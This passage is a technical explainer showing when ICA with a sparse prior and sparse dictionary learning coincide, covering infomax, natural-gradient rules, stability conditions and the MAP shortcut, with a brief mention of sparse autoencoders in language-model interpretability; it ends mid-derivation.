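# When independent component analysis with a sparse prior and sparse dictionary learning are the same method

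## What do independent component analysis and sparse coding each assume?

Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse dictionary learning are methods for finding hidden variables behind measurements, such as the sound levels at several microphones or the pixels of a small image patch. Both model each data vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with weights that change from one vector to the next. ICA assumes that the weights are statistically independent, while sparse dictionary learning assumes that only a few of them are active at a time. Independence and sparsity are different properties, but under certain conditions the two methods reduce to the same calculation.

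*A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1994) presented the ICA algorithm now known as infomax. Their 1995 journal paper, *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution*, described it more fully. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) proposed sparse coding with a learned dictionary.

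The comparison matters again because of language models. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long vector of numbers, called activations, whose individual entries rarely have a clear meaning. Interpretability researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on large collections of these vectors. An SAE is a network that encodes each vector into a few active latents, usually in one step, and rebuilds it from a learned set of directions, which usually far outnumber the vector's entries. This is close to sparse dictionary learning with a fast encoder. If an SAE is also an ICA estimator, theorems about when ICA recovers the true sources might apply to the directions that researchers find in language models; otherwise, those directions need some other justification.

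### The linear model

Suppose two people talk in a room with two microphones. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two speech signals at one instant, and x₁ and x₂ the two recordings:

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂

x₂ = s₁ + s₂

In matrix form this is x = As, where A has the columns (2, 1) and (1, 1). With a noise term added, the general model is

x = As + ε

Here x is a data vector with n entries, s is a vector of m sources, A is an n × m matrix, and ε is noise. ICA researchers call A the mixing matrix, and sparse-coding researchers call it the dictionary. The columns of A, written a₁, …, aₘ, are the atoms. Each hidden variable sᵢ is called a "source" in ICA, a "coefficient" in sparse coding and a "latent" in work on SAEs.

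If A were known in the two-microphone room, inverting it would give s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and s₂ = 2x₂ − x₁. The inverse matrix W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and each row is a filter, a set of weights that recovers one source from the recordings. Recordings of (6, 3) give sources of (3, 0), so only the first person was speaking. The problem is hard because A and s are both unknown, and without further assumptions infinitely many pairs fit the data.

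### What each method adds

Basic ICA also assumes that the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, A is square and invertible, and there is no noise. Independence means that the joint density is a product, p(s) = p₁(s₁)p₂(s₂)…pₘ(sₘ), so the value of one source carries no information about the others. This is stronger than zero correlation. For example, a pair of variables that is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0) has zero correlation, but the variables are dependent because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. The pair is also sparse, since exactly one variable is nonzero each time, so sparsity alone doesn't guarantee independence.

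These assumptions can be enough to separate sources in practice. Bell and Sejnowski combined five speech recordings into incomprehensible mixtures, using random weights between 0.2 and 4, and trained their network on the mixtures alone. After about 500,000 presentations of data points, each output carried a different recording, which made up 95% of the output on average.

According to Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), two of ICA's assumptions are limitations. ICA has no separate model of noise, and it can't handle an overcomplete dictionary, one with more atoms than the data have dimensions. Sparse coding drops both restrictions and instead assumes that a few atoms are enough to describe each data point. Signal processing had already used sparse descriptions, but with ready-made dictionaries such as wavelets. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*,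 credit Olshausen and Field with learning the dictionary from data.

Suppose a third speaker's voice reaches the two microphones with weights (1, 2). The recordings (6, 3) no longer determine the sources, because the source values (3 + t, −3t, t) reproduce them for any number t. No filter matrix can therefore undo the mixing. The sum of the absolute values of the sources is smallest at t = 0, where only the first person speaks, so a sparsity penalty on this sum selects that solution.

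### The two optimisation problems

Given data vectors x(1), …, x(T), maximum-likelihood ICA chooses the filters under which the observed data are most probable:

**ICA:** maximise over W

log|det W| + (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ log pᵢ(wᵢ·x(t))

The vector wᵢ is the i-th row of W, wᵢ·x(t) is the estimate of source i at data point t, and pᵢ is the density the modeller assumes for that source. The log-determinant, log|det W|, corrects for how W stretches space, and it falls towards minus infinity when filters shrink to zero or become copies of one another.

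Sparse dictionary learning chooses the atoms and the coefficients together:

**Sparse dictionary learning:** minimise over A and s(1), …, s(T)

(1/T) Σₜ [ ½‖x(t) − As(t)‖² + λ Σᵢ φ(sᵢ(t)) ], with ‖aᵢ‖ = 1 for every atom

The squared length ‖x(t) − As(t)‖² is the reconstruction error, φ is a penalty on active coefficients, and the positive number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried |s|, log(1 + s²) and −exp(−s²) as penalties, with similar results. Each gives a smaller total penalty when activity is concentrated in one coefficient than when it is spread out. With φ(s) = |s|, for instance, the total penalty is 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 1.42 for (0.71, 0.71), a vector of the same length.

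| | Basic ICA | Sparse dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the sources | independent, at most one Gaussian | few active at once |
| Number of sources | equal to the data dimension | any, often larger than the data dimension |
| Noise | none | allowed, as reconstruction error |
| Unknowns | the filters W | the dictionary A and the coefficients of every data point |
| Sources for a new data point | one multiplication, s = Wx | a new minimisation |

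The two objectives have more in common than the table shows. The sparsity penalty is a sum with one term per coefficient, and Olshausen and Field pointed out that such a sum can serve as the negative logarithm of a prior in which the coefficients are independent. The form of the penalty therefore brings independence into sparse coding too. If an ICA model assumes the Laplace density p(s) = (1/√2)exp(−√2|s|), then log p(s) is −√2|s| plus a constant, and the ICA objective contains the same sum of absolute values as the sparse-coding objective.

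"Sparse" means different things in the two methods. A source with a Laplace density is often close to zero but almost never exactly zero, and since ICA only multiplies the data by W, its estimates aren't exactly zero either. The absolute-value penalty in sparse coding does produce exact zeros. Mairal and colleagues give a closed-form solution for orthogonal atoms of unit length. Each coefficient is the inner product of its atom with the data, moved towards zero by λ, or exactly zero if the inner product is smaller than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0.5, inner products of 3 and 0.2 become coefficients of 2.5 and 0. The penalty shrinks the large coefficient even when the data have no noise.

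### Super-Gaussian sources

The densities that link the two methods are super-Gaussian: compared with a Gaussian of the same variance, they have a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. The usual measure is excess kurtosis,

kurt(s) = E[(s − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3

where E is the average, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation of s. Subtracting 3 makes the Gaussian value exactly 0. A Laplace density with scale b has fourth moment 24b⁴ and variance 2b², so its excess kurtosis is 24/4 − 3 = 3. For the logistic density, whose cumulative distribution is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−s)), the fourth moment is 7π⁴/15 and the variance π²/3, which gives 4.2 − 3 = 1.2.

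"Mostly near zero, occasionally large" is a fair description of such densities once the variance is fixed, as the probabilities below show.

| Density | Excess kurtosis | Within 0.1σ of zero | Between 1σ and 2σ from zero | Beyond 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 8.0% | 27.2% | 0.27% |
| Logistic | 1.2 | 9.0% | 22.9% | 0.86% |
| Laplace | 3 | 13.2% | 18.4% | 1.4% |

A Laplace source is very close to zero more often than a Gaussian source of equal variance, takes middling values less often, and takes extreme values about five times as often. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) stress in *Natural Image Statistics* that the variances must be equal, because a source that is always small is merely weak, and multiplying it by a constant would make it larger.

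*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives an identity that explains why kurtosis is sensitive to this pattern. If z is the source rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, its excess kurtosis equals E[(z² − 1)²] − 2. The squared term is zero only at z = ±1 and grows as z moves toward 0 or out into the tails, so kurtosis rises as probability moves from the shoulders around z = ±1 into the centre and the tails.

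Forré also warns against treating kurtosis as a measure of tails in general. A source that equals a or −a with probability p each, and is otherwise zero, has excess kurtosis (1 − 6p)/(2p). At p = 0.01 this is 47, even though the source is zero 98% of the time and has no tails beyond ±a. At p = 1/6 it is exactly 0, even though the source is far from Gaussian. ICA theory therefore requires sources to be non-Gaussian, which is a weaker condition than nonzero kurtosis.

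Non-Gaussianity is also a weaker assumption than sparsity. A uniformly distributed source has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and ICA can recover it given a suitable pᵢ, whereas a method that only looks for sparse outputs would fail. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the mean brightness of an image patch often has a nearly uniform distribution, and that maximising sparseness on data that still contain it gives misleading results. The original infomax algorithm has a similar bias. *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources* (1997) reports that the algorithm's S-shaped output function is especially suited to super-Gaussian sources, and extends the method to mixtures of both kinds. The overlap between ICA and sparse coding is therefore limited to ICA with a sparse prior, which assumes a super-Gaussian density for every source.

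### Order, sign and scale

Even a perfect method can't recover the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its atom leaves the data unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of both. The numbering of the sources is also arbitrary. In Bell and Sejnowski's speech experiment, the third and fifth recordings came out in swapped positions, four of the five recordings had their signs flipped, and the scale factors ranged from about 2 to about 4.

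ICA researchers usually fix the scale by giving every source unit variance. In sparse coding, the scale must be constrained because halving all the coefficients and doubling all the atoms lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Otherwise, the coefficients would shrink towards zero and the atoms would grow without limit. The condition ‖aᵢ‖ = 1 in the optimisation problem prevents this. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the length of each atom during learning so that all coefficients kept equal variance.

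### Whitening and the rotation that remains

Many ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means linearly transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Let C be the covariance matrix of the centred data x, and write it as C = EDEᵀ, with its eigenvectors in the columns of E and its eigenvalues on the diagonal of D. Then V = ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ is a whitening matrix, and z = Vx are the whitened data.

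The whitened data are z = (VA)s, and if the sources have unit variance, the covariance of z is (VA)(VA)ᵀ. Whitening makes this covariance the identity matrix, so VA must be orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This reduces the number of free parameters from n² for an arbitrary n × n matrix to n(n − 1)/2. With two microphones, there is one angle to estimate instead of four matrix entries.

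Covariances don't determine that angle. In the two-speaker example, the recordings have variances 5 and 2 and covariance 3. A mixing matrix with the rows (√5, 0) and (3/√5, 1/√5) produces the same three numbers, but it describes a different room, where the second voice never reaches the first microphone.

Whitening is only a convenience in ICA, but it changes the problem in sparse coding. Any invertible transformation of the data only adds a constant to the ICA log-likelihood, and the optimal filters change to match. In sparse coding, whitening changes how much weight the squared error gives to each direction of the data. Olshausen and Field filtered their images this way because the squared error on raw images gives too much weight to coarse, low-frequency structure.

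ICA uses the shape of the source distributions to find the remaining angle, but it cannot do this when the sources are Gaussian. The joint density of independent Gaussian sources with unit variance is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the length of s. If Q is any orthogonal matrix, the rotated sources Qs are therefore also independent Gaussians with unit variance. Applying the mixing matrix AQᵀ to Qs gives the same data as applying A to s, so no amount of data can distinguish AQᵀ from A. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because there is no second one to rotate it into. If several Gaussian sources occur among non-Gaussian ones, only the Gaussian ones stay mixed.

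With Laplace sources, the kurtosis of a mixture depends on the angle. Forré shows that a mixture w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ of independent unit-variance sources, with w₁² + w₂² = 1, has excess kurtosis w₁⁴kurt(s₁) + w₂⁴kurt(s₂). For two Laplace sources, this is 3 when the mixture contains only one source and falls to 1.5 when both contribute equally, at 45 degrees. An algorithm can therefore recover the sources by rotating the whitened data until the kurtosis peaks. For two Gaussian sources, the formula gives 0 at every angle.

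## Why is infomax a maximum-likelihood method with a sparse prior?

Bell and Sejnowski used a one-layer network that multiplies its input by W and squashes each result into the range from 0 to 1. They looked for the weights with which the outputs carry the most information about the input. This problem includes no model of the sources or their densities, but its solution is the same as that of maximum-likelihood ICA with the slope of the squashing function as the assumed density of each source.

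### From output entropy to likelihood

The network computes weighted inputs u = Wx and outputs yᵢ = g(uᵢ), where g rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The information that y carries about x is H(y) − H(y|x), where H(y) is the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how evenly they spread over their range, and H(y|x) is the part of that entropy that comes from noise. In a noiseless network with continuous outputs, H(y|x) is minus infinity, but it doesn't depend on the weights, so maximising the information means maximising H(y) alone.

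Take a single input x and a single output y = g(x) first. Where g is steep, it spreads nearby inputs apart and thins out their density, so the output density is p(x)/g′(x). Entropy is the average of minus the log density, which gives

H(y) = H(x) + E[log g′(x)]

A variable between 0 and 1 has the greatest entropy when it is uniform. The output is uniform when g is the cumulative distribution function of x, because then g′(x) = p(x) and the output's density, p(x)/g′(x), is 1 everywhere.

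With n inputs and n outputs, the slope becomes the factor by which the network expands a small volume around x. Multiplication by W contributes |det W| to this factor, and the squashing contributes the product of the slopes g′(uᵢ). Hence

H(y) = H(x) + log|det W| + Σᵢ E[log g′(wᵢ·x)]

The likelihood comes from the same change of variables. If the sources are independent with densities pᵢ, and s = Wx, the density of a data vector is

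p(x) = |det W| p₁(w₁·x) p₂(w₂·x) … pₙ(wₙ·x)

and its expected logarithm is

L(W) = log|det W| + Σᵢ E[log pᵢ(wᵢ·x)]

If g is the cumulative distribution function of the assumed source, then g′ = pᵢ and the two expressions agree term by term, so H(y) = H(x) + L(W). The entropy of the data, H(x), does not depend on W, so the weights that maximise the output entropy are the maximum-likelihood filters.

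Forré writes the expected log-likelihood as −KL − H(x), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true data distribution to the model, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Substituting this into the last equation gives H(y) = −KL. The output entropy therefore never exceeds zero, and it reaches zero only if the model matches the true distribution exactly.

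Several people found this connection within about a year. In *A Context-Sensitive Generalization of ICA* (1996), Pearlmutter and Parra derived the ICA learning rule by fitting a density to the data, and identified the assumed source density with the derivative of Bell and Sejnowski's squashing function. They pointed out that the algorithm uses the squashed outputs only as a convenient step in computing derivatives. According to *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources*, Jean-François Cardoso showed in a 1997 paper that the infomax and maximum-likelihood objectives differ by the constant H(x). David MacKay also worked from the likelihood in a 1996 manuscript and obtained a faster learning rule. In *Independent Component Analysis Using an Extended Infomax Algorithm* (1999), Lee, Girolami and Sejnowski trace the use of maximum likelihood in source separation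 back to Gaeta and Lacoume in 1990.

### What the log-determinant does

Without the log|det W| term, every filter would shrink to zero, because that puts each estimated source at the peak of its super-Gaussian density. The term also keeps two filters from converging on the same strong source. For two filters of unit length at an angle θ, |det W| = sin θ, so the term falls from 0 when they are perpendicular to −0.69 at 30 degrees and −4.05 at 1 degree.

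The density terms are also necessary. If g were linear, its slope would be constant, so only log|det W| would depend on the weights, and maximizing it would make them grow without limit, as Bell and Sejnowski noted. With a unit-variance Laplace prior, multiplying a filter by c adds log c to the objective but also multiplies the penalty √2·E|uᵢ| by c. The two effects balance when E|uᵢ| = 1/√2, the mean absolute value of a unit-variance Laplace source, so the likelihood fixes the scale of the filters without any constraint on their length.

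### The prior in the logistic function

Bell and Sejnowski used the logistic function g(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Its slope is g(u)(1 − g(u)), so the log density that it implies for each source is

log g′(u) = −2 log cosh(u/2) − log 4

Near zero, the log density of the logistic prior is roughly −u²/4 − log 4, a parabola like the log density of a Gaussian. For large |u| it approaches −|u|, a straight line on each side like the log density of a Laplace variable, and at u = 4 it is already −4.04. The logistic prior is therefore a smoothed version of the Laplace prior, super-Gaussian but less sharply peaked. A researcher who runs the original infomax algorithm thus assumes sparse sources, even if unintentionally.

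Later accounts often use a slightly different prior from the logistic. *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry* (Cardoso, 2022) and *Stochastic algorithms with descent guarantees for ICA* (Ablin, Gramfort and colleagues, 2019) associate infomax with the penalty log cosh(u), which corresponds to a density proportional to 1/cosh(u). That density has an excess kurtosis of 2, compared with 1.2 for the logistic. The difference rarely matters, as explained below.

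### The learning rules

To climb the likelihood, differentiate it with respect to W. The derivative of log|det W| is the inverse of the transpose, (Wᵀ)⁻¹. The derivative of log pᵢ(wᵢ·x) with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is η(uᵢ)xⱼ, where η is the slope of the log density, known as its score. Together,

∂L/∂W = (Wᵀ)⁻¹ + E[η(u)xᵀ]

where η acts on each entry of u separately. The score of the logistic density is 1 − 2y, which equals −tanh(u/2), so the update after one data point is

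ΔW ∝ (Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2y)xᵀ

This is exactly the infomax rule. The second term reduces weights that drive the outputs towards 0 or 1. The first term opposes this reduction and becomes very large when W is close to singular, which pushes apart filters that have become too similar.

The rule is slow, partly because every step requires a matrix inverse. Multiplying the gradient on the right by WᵀW removes the inverse and gives the natural-gradient rule

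ΔW ∝ (I + E[η(u)uᵀ])W

which for the logistic prior is ΔW ∝ (I − E[tanh(u/2)uᵀ])W. Amari and colleagues published this update in 1996 as the natural gradient, Cardoso and Laheld as the relative gradient, and MacKay as the covariant algorithm. It is sometimes presented as an approximate Newton step, but Forré shows that it is an exact gradient once the size of a step is measured relative to the current W. A change is then a multiplication of W by a matrix close to the identity, and the same multiplication counts as equally large wherever W happens to be.

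Multiplying this update by the mixing matrix A gives a rule for the product WA in which A no longer appears separately, which isn't true of the plain gradient. In practice, if two rooms have the same speakers but different microphone positions, and training starts from the same WA in both, the estimated sources change in the same way, even if the microphones in one room are so close together that A is nearly singular.

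Both rules have the same fixed points, where E[η(uᵢ)uⱼ] is 0 when i ≠ j and −1 when i = j. The first condition is a stronger form of decorrelation, in which a nonlinear function of each output must be uncorrelated with every other output. The second sets the scale of each output.

### Two Laplace sources

Take two independent Laplace sources with unit variance, and let the data be white, so that W only has to be a rotation. Then log|det W| is always zero, and under the Laplace prior the log-likelihood of a data point is

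−log 2 − √2(|u₁| + |u₂|)

Only the sum of absolute values can change. With the correct axes, each output is one source with a mean absolute value of 1/√2 = 0.707, so the sum averages 1.414. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the outputs are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. The sum or difference of two independent zero-mean Laplace variables with scale b has a mean absolute value of 3b/2. Here b = 1/√2, so after dividing by √2, each output has a mean absolute value of 0.75, and the sum averages 1.5.

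The rotation lowers the expected log-likelihood by √2 × (1.5 − 1.414), or about 0.12 nats per sample, where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms. Over 1,000 samples the expected difference is 121 nats, so the data are about e¹²¹ times as probable under the correct axes as under the rotated ones. Choosing the best scale for the rotated filters only reduces the loss from 0.121 to 0.118 nats per sample.

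The same numbers apply to the infomax network. If g is the Laplace cumulative distribution function, the correct filters give two independent uniform outputs with a joint entropy of 0, while filters at 45 degrees give a joint entropy of −0.12.

The result depends on the true sources. The table below gives the summed mean absolute value for three kinds of unit-variance source, with the change in log-likelihood under the Laplace prior in brackets.

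| Rotation from the correct axes | Laplace sources | Gaussian sources | Uniform sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.414 (0) | 1.596 (0) | 1.732 (0) |
| 22.5° | 1.465 (−0.072) | 1.596 (0) | 1.692 (+0.057) |
| 45° | 1.500 (−0.121) | 1.596 (0) | 1.633 (+0.140) |

For Gaussian sources, the likelihood is flat in the rotation angle, because a rotation leaves their joint density unchanged. A Gaussian prior also makes the likelihood flat for any true sources, including Laplace ones, because the prior depends only on the length of u. Pearlmutter and Parra make the same point about unwhitened data, where Gaussian densities in the model leave W a great deal of freedom and give its coordinate system no special status.

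With a sparse prior, the likelihood for two uniform sources is highest at the worst possible angle, where each output mixes both sources equally. The mixture has a triangular distribution, which is more peaked than either source's, so the sparse prior assigns it a higher probability. Pearlmutter and Parra report this failure in practice, when conventional ICA rotated two uniform sources by 45 degrees.

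### Why the prior need not be exact

Infomax separates speech well even though the true source densities aren't known in advance and no recorded voice is exactly logistic. This is partly because the true sources satisfy the stopping conditions under any prior. If s₁ and s₂ are independent and have zero mean, then E[η(s₁)s₂] = E[η(s₁)]E[s₂] = 0 for every function η with a finite average. A wrong prior changes the scale of the outputs, but the separated sources remain a stationary point of the likelihood. Cardoso stresses that this holds regardless of the source model.

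A stationary point could still be a minimum or a saddle, as it is for uniform sources under the Laplace prior. To see which, rotate two unit-variance sources by a small angle θ and follow the penalty log cosh(u). The first output is approximately s₁(1 − θ²/2) + θs₂. Expanding log cosh around s₁ and averaging, the term in θ vanishes because the sources are independent with zero mean, and the penalty on this output changes by

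(θ²/2) · E[sech²(s₁) − s₁tanh(s₁)]

The second output contributes the same expression with s₂. If the expectation is positive, any small rotation increases the penalty and lowers the likelihood, so the correct axes are a local maximum. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, prove the general result. When the estimates have unit variance and are uncorrelated, maximum likelihood with the log-cosh prior is locally consistent if, for every source,

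E[sech²(s) − s tanh(s)] > 0

The values for the three unit-variance sources are as follows.

| Source | E[sech²(s)] | E[s tanh(s)] | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.677 | 0.529 | +0.148 |
| Gaussian | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.542 | 0.668 | −0.126 |

Only the sign of the expectation has to be right, and a small error in the prior doesn't normally change it, so the logistic, Laplace and 1/cosh priors can all separate the same speech recordings. Researchers can also choose a prior for speed. Ablin and colleagues replace log cosh(u) with the Huber function, which is u²/2 for |u| below 1 and |u| − ½ otherwise, because it is faster to compute.

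*Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources* compares a rule using the Laplace prior with one using the logistic function on mixtures of ten sound recordings. The Laplace rule, whose score depends only on the sign of each output, reached the solution faster, although the logistic density was closer to the densities of the sounds. But on twenty sources that included Gaussian noise, the Laplace rule didn't fully separate the noise.

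With a wrong prior, the estimated filters still approach the correct ones as the amount of data grows, but their random errors are larger than they would be with the true densities.

One source can fail its own condition without making the solution unstable, because stability depends on the sum of the two contributions in each pair. A uniform source paired with a Laplace source gives 0.148 − 0.126, which is still positive. Forré reaches a similar conclusion without fixing the variances. He rescales each source so that E[s tanh(s)] = 1, defines ζ = E[s²]E[sech²(s)], and requires the product of the two ζ values to exceed 1 for every pair. Laplace sources have ζ = 1.414, logistic sources 1.134 and uniform sources 0.762. A Laplace and a uniform source are therefore stable together, with a product of 1.08, but a logistic and a uniform source (0.86) or two uniform sources (0.58) are not. Gaussian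 sources have ζ = 1 whatever the prior, so the product for two of them is always exactly at the stability boundary.

Researchers often shorten this to "use tanh when the kurtosis is positive". Forré's counterexample is a source that is almost always 1 or −1, but equals 100 or −100 five times in a million. Its excess kurtosis is about 451, yet its ζ is only about 0.46, so the log-cosh prior can't keep two such sources separated. The rare large values dominate the kurtosis because it uses fourth powers, whereas tanh is nearly constant for large inputs.

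All these conditions are local, and a correct prior doesn't guarantee that an algorithm finds the right axes from a distant start. Forré constructs two sources that cluster around −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and gives the algorithm their exact density. The correct axes attract nearby solutions, but so do the axes at 45 degrees, where the outputs are dependent. Step sizes also cause problems. Ablin and colleagues note that infomax can converge extremely slowly on real data, or fail to converge.

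### Extended infomax

Hyvärinen and his co-authors show the failure on sub-Gaussian sources with two whitened mixtures of uniform sources. A scatter plot of such data is a square, and the correct directions are parallel to its edges. After several hundred iterations, the natural-gradient algorithm with the score −2 tanh(u) had not found these directions. The same algorithm found them with the score tanh(u) − u, but that score gave completely wrong directions for super-Gaussian sources.

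The second score belongs to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unit variance and means of 1 and −1. This density has a flattened top and an excess kurtosis of −0.5. Putting it into the stability condition for unit-variance sources gives

E[s tanh(s) − sech²(s)] > 0

which is the earlier condition with the sign reversed. So for practically every source, one of the two priors works, and the exception is a source for which the expectation is exactly zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that a family of just two densities is enough for ICA. The modeller has to make one binary choice per source instead of estimating a whole density.

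Extended infomax makes that choice during training. Lee and colleagues use the update

ΔW ∝ (I − K tanh(u)uᵀ − uuᵀ)W

where K is a diagonal matrix with one entry kᵢ for each output. An entry of 1 selects a super-Gaussian prior and an entry of −1 selects the two-Gaussian mixture. The algorithm sets

kᵢ = sign(E[sech²(uᵢ)]E[uᵢ²] − E[uᵢtanh(uᵢ)])

from its current estimates, which for unit-variance outputs is the sign of the stability expression. The extra term −uuᵀ adds a Gaussian factor to both priors. For kᵢ = 1 the implied density is proportional to exp(−u²/2)/cosh(u). Lee and colleagues print the square of 1/cosh(u) here, but that would double the tanh term in their rule.

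Extended infomax separated all twenty sources in a test set: ten soundtracks, six recordings of speech and other sounds, three uniform noise signals and one Gaussian noise signal. It also isolated eye blinks and mains interference in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Mains interference suits the second prior because a pure sine wave has an excess kurtosis of −1.5.

Switching slightly increases the error when it isn't needed. On mixtures of ten super-Gaussian sounds, both versions of infomax converged, but the original had the lower error. Three of the sounds were close to Gaussian, so slight changes in the estimates kept flipping their kᵢ. Lowering the learning rate during training reduced the effect. Hyvärinen and colleagues also warn that the test can select the wrong prior if the outputs don't have unit variance, a normalisation that implementations often omit. Their algorithm,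 FastICA, rescales the outputs after every step and adjusts to both sub-Gaussian and super-Gaussian sources with tanh alone. It separated the uniform and the super-Gaussian mixtures in a couple of iterations.

The likelihood allows any density for pᵢ, so Pearlmutter and Parra used weighted sums of logistic densities whose means depended on the recent past of each source. This separated the uniform sources, and even sounds that they had distorted until their histograms were Gaussian. For two such sounds, the error in the unmixing matrix fell from 0.476 with no history to 0.057 with one earlier time step and 0.015 with two. Infomax can't do this because it treats the data points as unordered. But fitting a flexible density requires enough data. Lee and colleagues found that the method could fail on brain recordings, and suspected that about 600 time points were too few to estimate the density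 reliably.

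## Under what conditions does sparse coding give the same dictionary as ICA?

Bell and Sejnowski's infomax and Olshausen and Field's sparse coding can start from the same probabilistic model. Infomax maximises the likelihood, but sparse coding maximises an approximation that drops the log-determinant, so their dictionaries differ. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, reinterpreted sparse coding as maximum likelihood and found a formal relationship to infomax. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, give a full derivation.

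### From the noisy model to the ICA likelihood

In the model x = As + ε, let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate, and let the sources be independent with sparse densities pᵢ. The probability of a data vector under a dictionary A is then

p(x|A) = ∫ p(x|A, s) p₁(s₁) … pₘ(sₘ) ds

The integral runs over every combination of source values that could have produced x, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well As matches x. Statisticians call p(x|A) the marginal likelihood because the sources no longer appear in it.

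Suppose A is square and invertible, and write v = As for the data before noise. Changing the variable of integration from s to v brings in the factor 1/|det A|:

p(x|A) = |det W| ∫ N(x − v) p₁(w₁·v) … pₙ(wₙ·v) dv

Here N is the Gaussian density of the noise. The integral is an average of the prior density over a small neighbourhood of x, with a radius of roughly σ. As σ goes to zero, the neighbourhood shrinks to the point x, and

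p(x|A) → |det W| p₁(w₁·x) … pₙ(wₙ·x)

This is the ICA likelihood of one data vector. For a square dictionary, then, noiseless sparse coding with an exact integral is ICA.

How small σ must be depends on the dictionary. If two unit-length atoms have cosine similarity μ and the sources have unit variance, the data have a standard deviation of √(1 − μ) in their narrowest direction. At μ = 0.99 this is 0.1, so noise with σ = 0.1 is as large as the signal in that direction, and the σ → 0 limit is a poor approximation.

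### What the MAP shortcut leaves out

To improve the dictionary by gradient ascent, one needs the derivative of log p(x|A). Lewicki and Olshausen show that it is the average of (x − As)sᵀ/σ² over all source vectors s, weighted by their probability given x. This average is expensive to compute. Olshausen and Field's algorithm replaces it with the value at a single point, the MAP estimate ŝ, which is the most probable source vector given x. The MAP estimate minimises

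‖x − As‖²/(2σ²) − Σᵢ log pᵢ(sᵢ)

Multiplying this by σ² gives the sparse-coding objective. For a unit-variance Laplace prior, the penalty is λ|s| with λ = √2σ², so a small penalty weight corresponds to low noise. The algorithm finds ŝ for each data point, then changes the dictionary in proportion to (x − Aŝ)ŝᵀ.

When the noise is low, ŝ is very close to A⁻¹x, so the shortcut estimates the sources well. It still gets the likelihood wrong, because an integral depends on the width of a peak as well as its height. Lewicki and Olshausen approximate the peak by a Gaussian, whose volume is proportional to (det H)^(−1/2), where

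H = AᵀA/σ² + B

and B is the curvature of the negative log prior at ŝ. For a square dictionary with vanishing noise, AᵀA/σ² dominates, and the volume becomes proportional to σⁿ/|det A|. The factor σⁿ is the same for every dictionary and cancels against the normalising constant of the noise. The factor 1/|det A| remains, and its logarithm is log|det W|. The MAP shortcut keeps the height and discards this volume, so it still gives the wrong likelihood when the noise vanishes.

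The learning rules show the same omission. At the MAP estimate, the gradient of the objective with respect to s is zero, so Aᵀ(x − Aŝ)/σ² = −η(ŝ), where η is the score of the prior. As the noise vanishes, with u = Wx, the two updates of a square dictionary become

MAP shortcut: ΔA ∝ −Wᵀη(u)uᵀ

Full likelihood: ΔA ∝ −Wᵀ(I + η(u)uᵀ)

The MAP update lacks the term −Wᵀ, whose j-th column is minus the filter wⱼ. Lewicki and Olshausen's corrected rule includes an extra term, −AH⁻¹, that supplies it. They multiply this rule by AAᵀ to make learning more stable, and in the noiseless limit the result is ΔA ∝ −A(I + η(u)uᵀ). This is the natural-gradient rule of infomax, written for the dictionary instead of the filters.

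### Atoms that grow without limit

The effect of the missing term is easiest to see with one source and one data dimension. Let x = as, where the true value of a is 1 and s is a unit-variance Laplace source, so that E|x| = 1/√2. Leaving out constants, the noiseless MAP objective is −1/a, and the ICA log-likelihood is −log a − 1/a.

| Atom length a | MAP objective | ICA log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
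| 0.5 | −2.00 | −1.31 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −1.19 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −2.40 |

The ICA log-likelihood peaks at the true atom length, while the MAP objective keeps increasing as the atom gets longer. A longer atom narrows the range of coefficients that fit each data point. Only the volume term penalizes this narrowing, and the MAP objective lacks that term.

Without a constraint on scale, the directions of the atoms are also lost. Any invertible dictionary can reproduce noiseless data exactly, and multiplying all its atoms by a large enough number makes the penalty arbitrarily small. Hoyer points out in *Non-negative Sparse Coding* that the solution then doesn't depend on the penalty. Sparse coding therefore needs to constrain the scale of either the coefficients, as in Olshausen and Field's algorithm, or the atoms, as in George Harpur's.

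### Does fixing the length of the atoms repair the objective?

A norm constraint stops the atoms from growing, but it doesn't fix the volume |det A|, which still depends on the angles between them. A calculation at the true dictionary shows whether this dependence matters.

Let the data be noiseless and the true dictionary square, with unit-length atoms. Write mᵢⱼ for the inner product aᵢ·aⱼ. As λ goes to zero, sparse coding with an absolute-value penalty minimises

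J(A) = E[|u₁| + … + |uₙ|], where u = A⁻¹x

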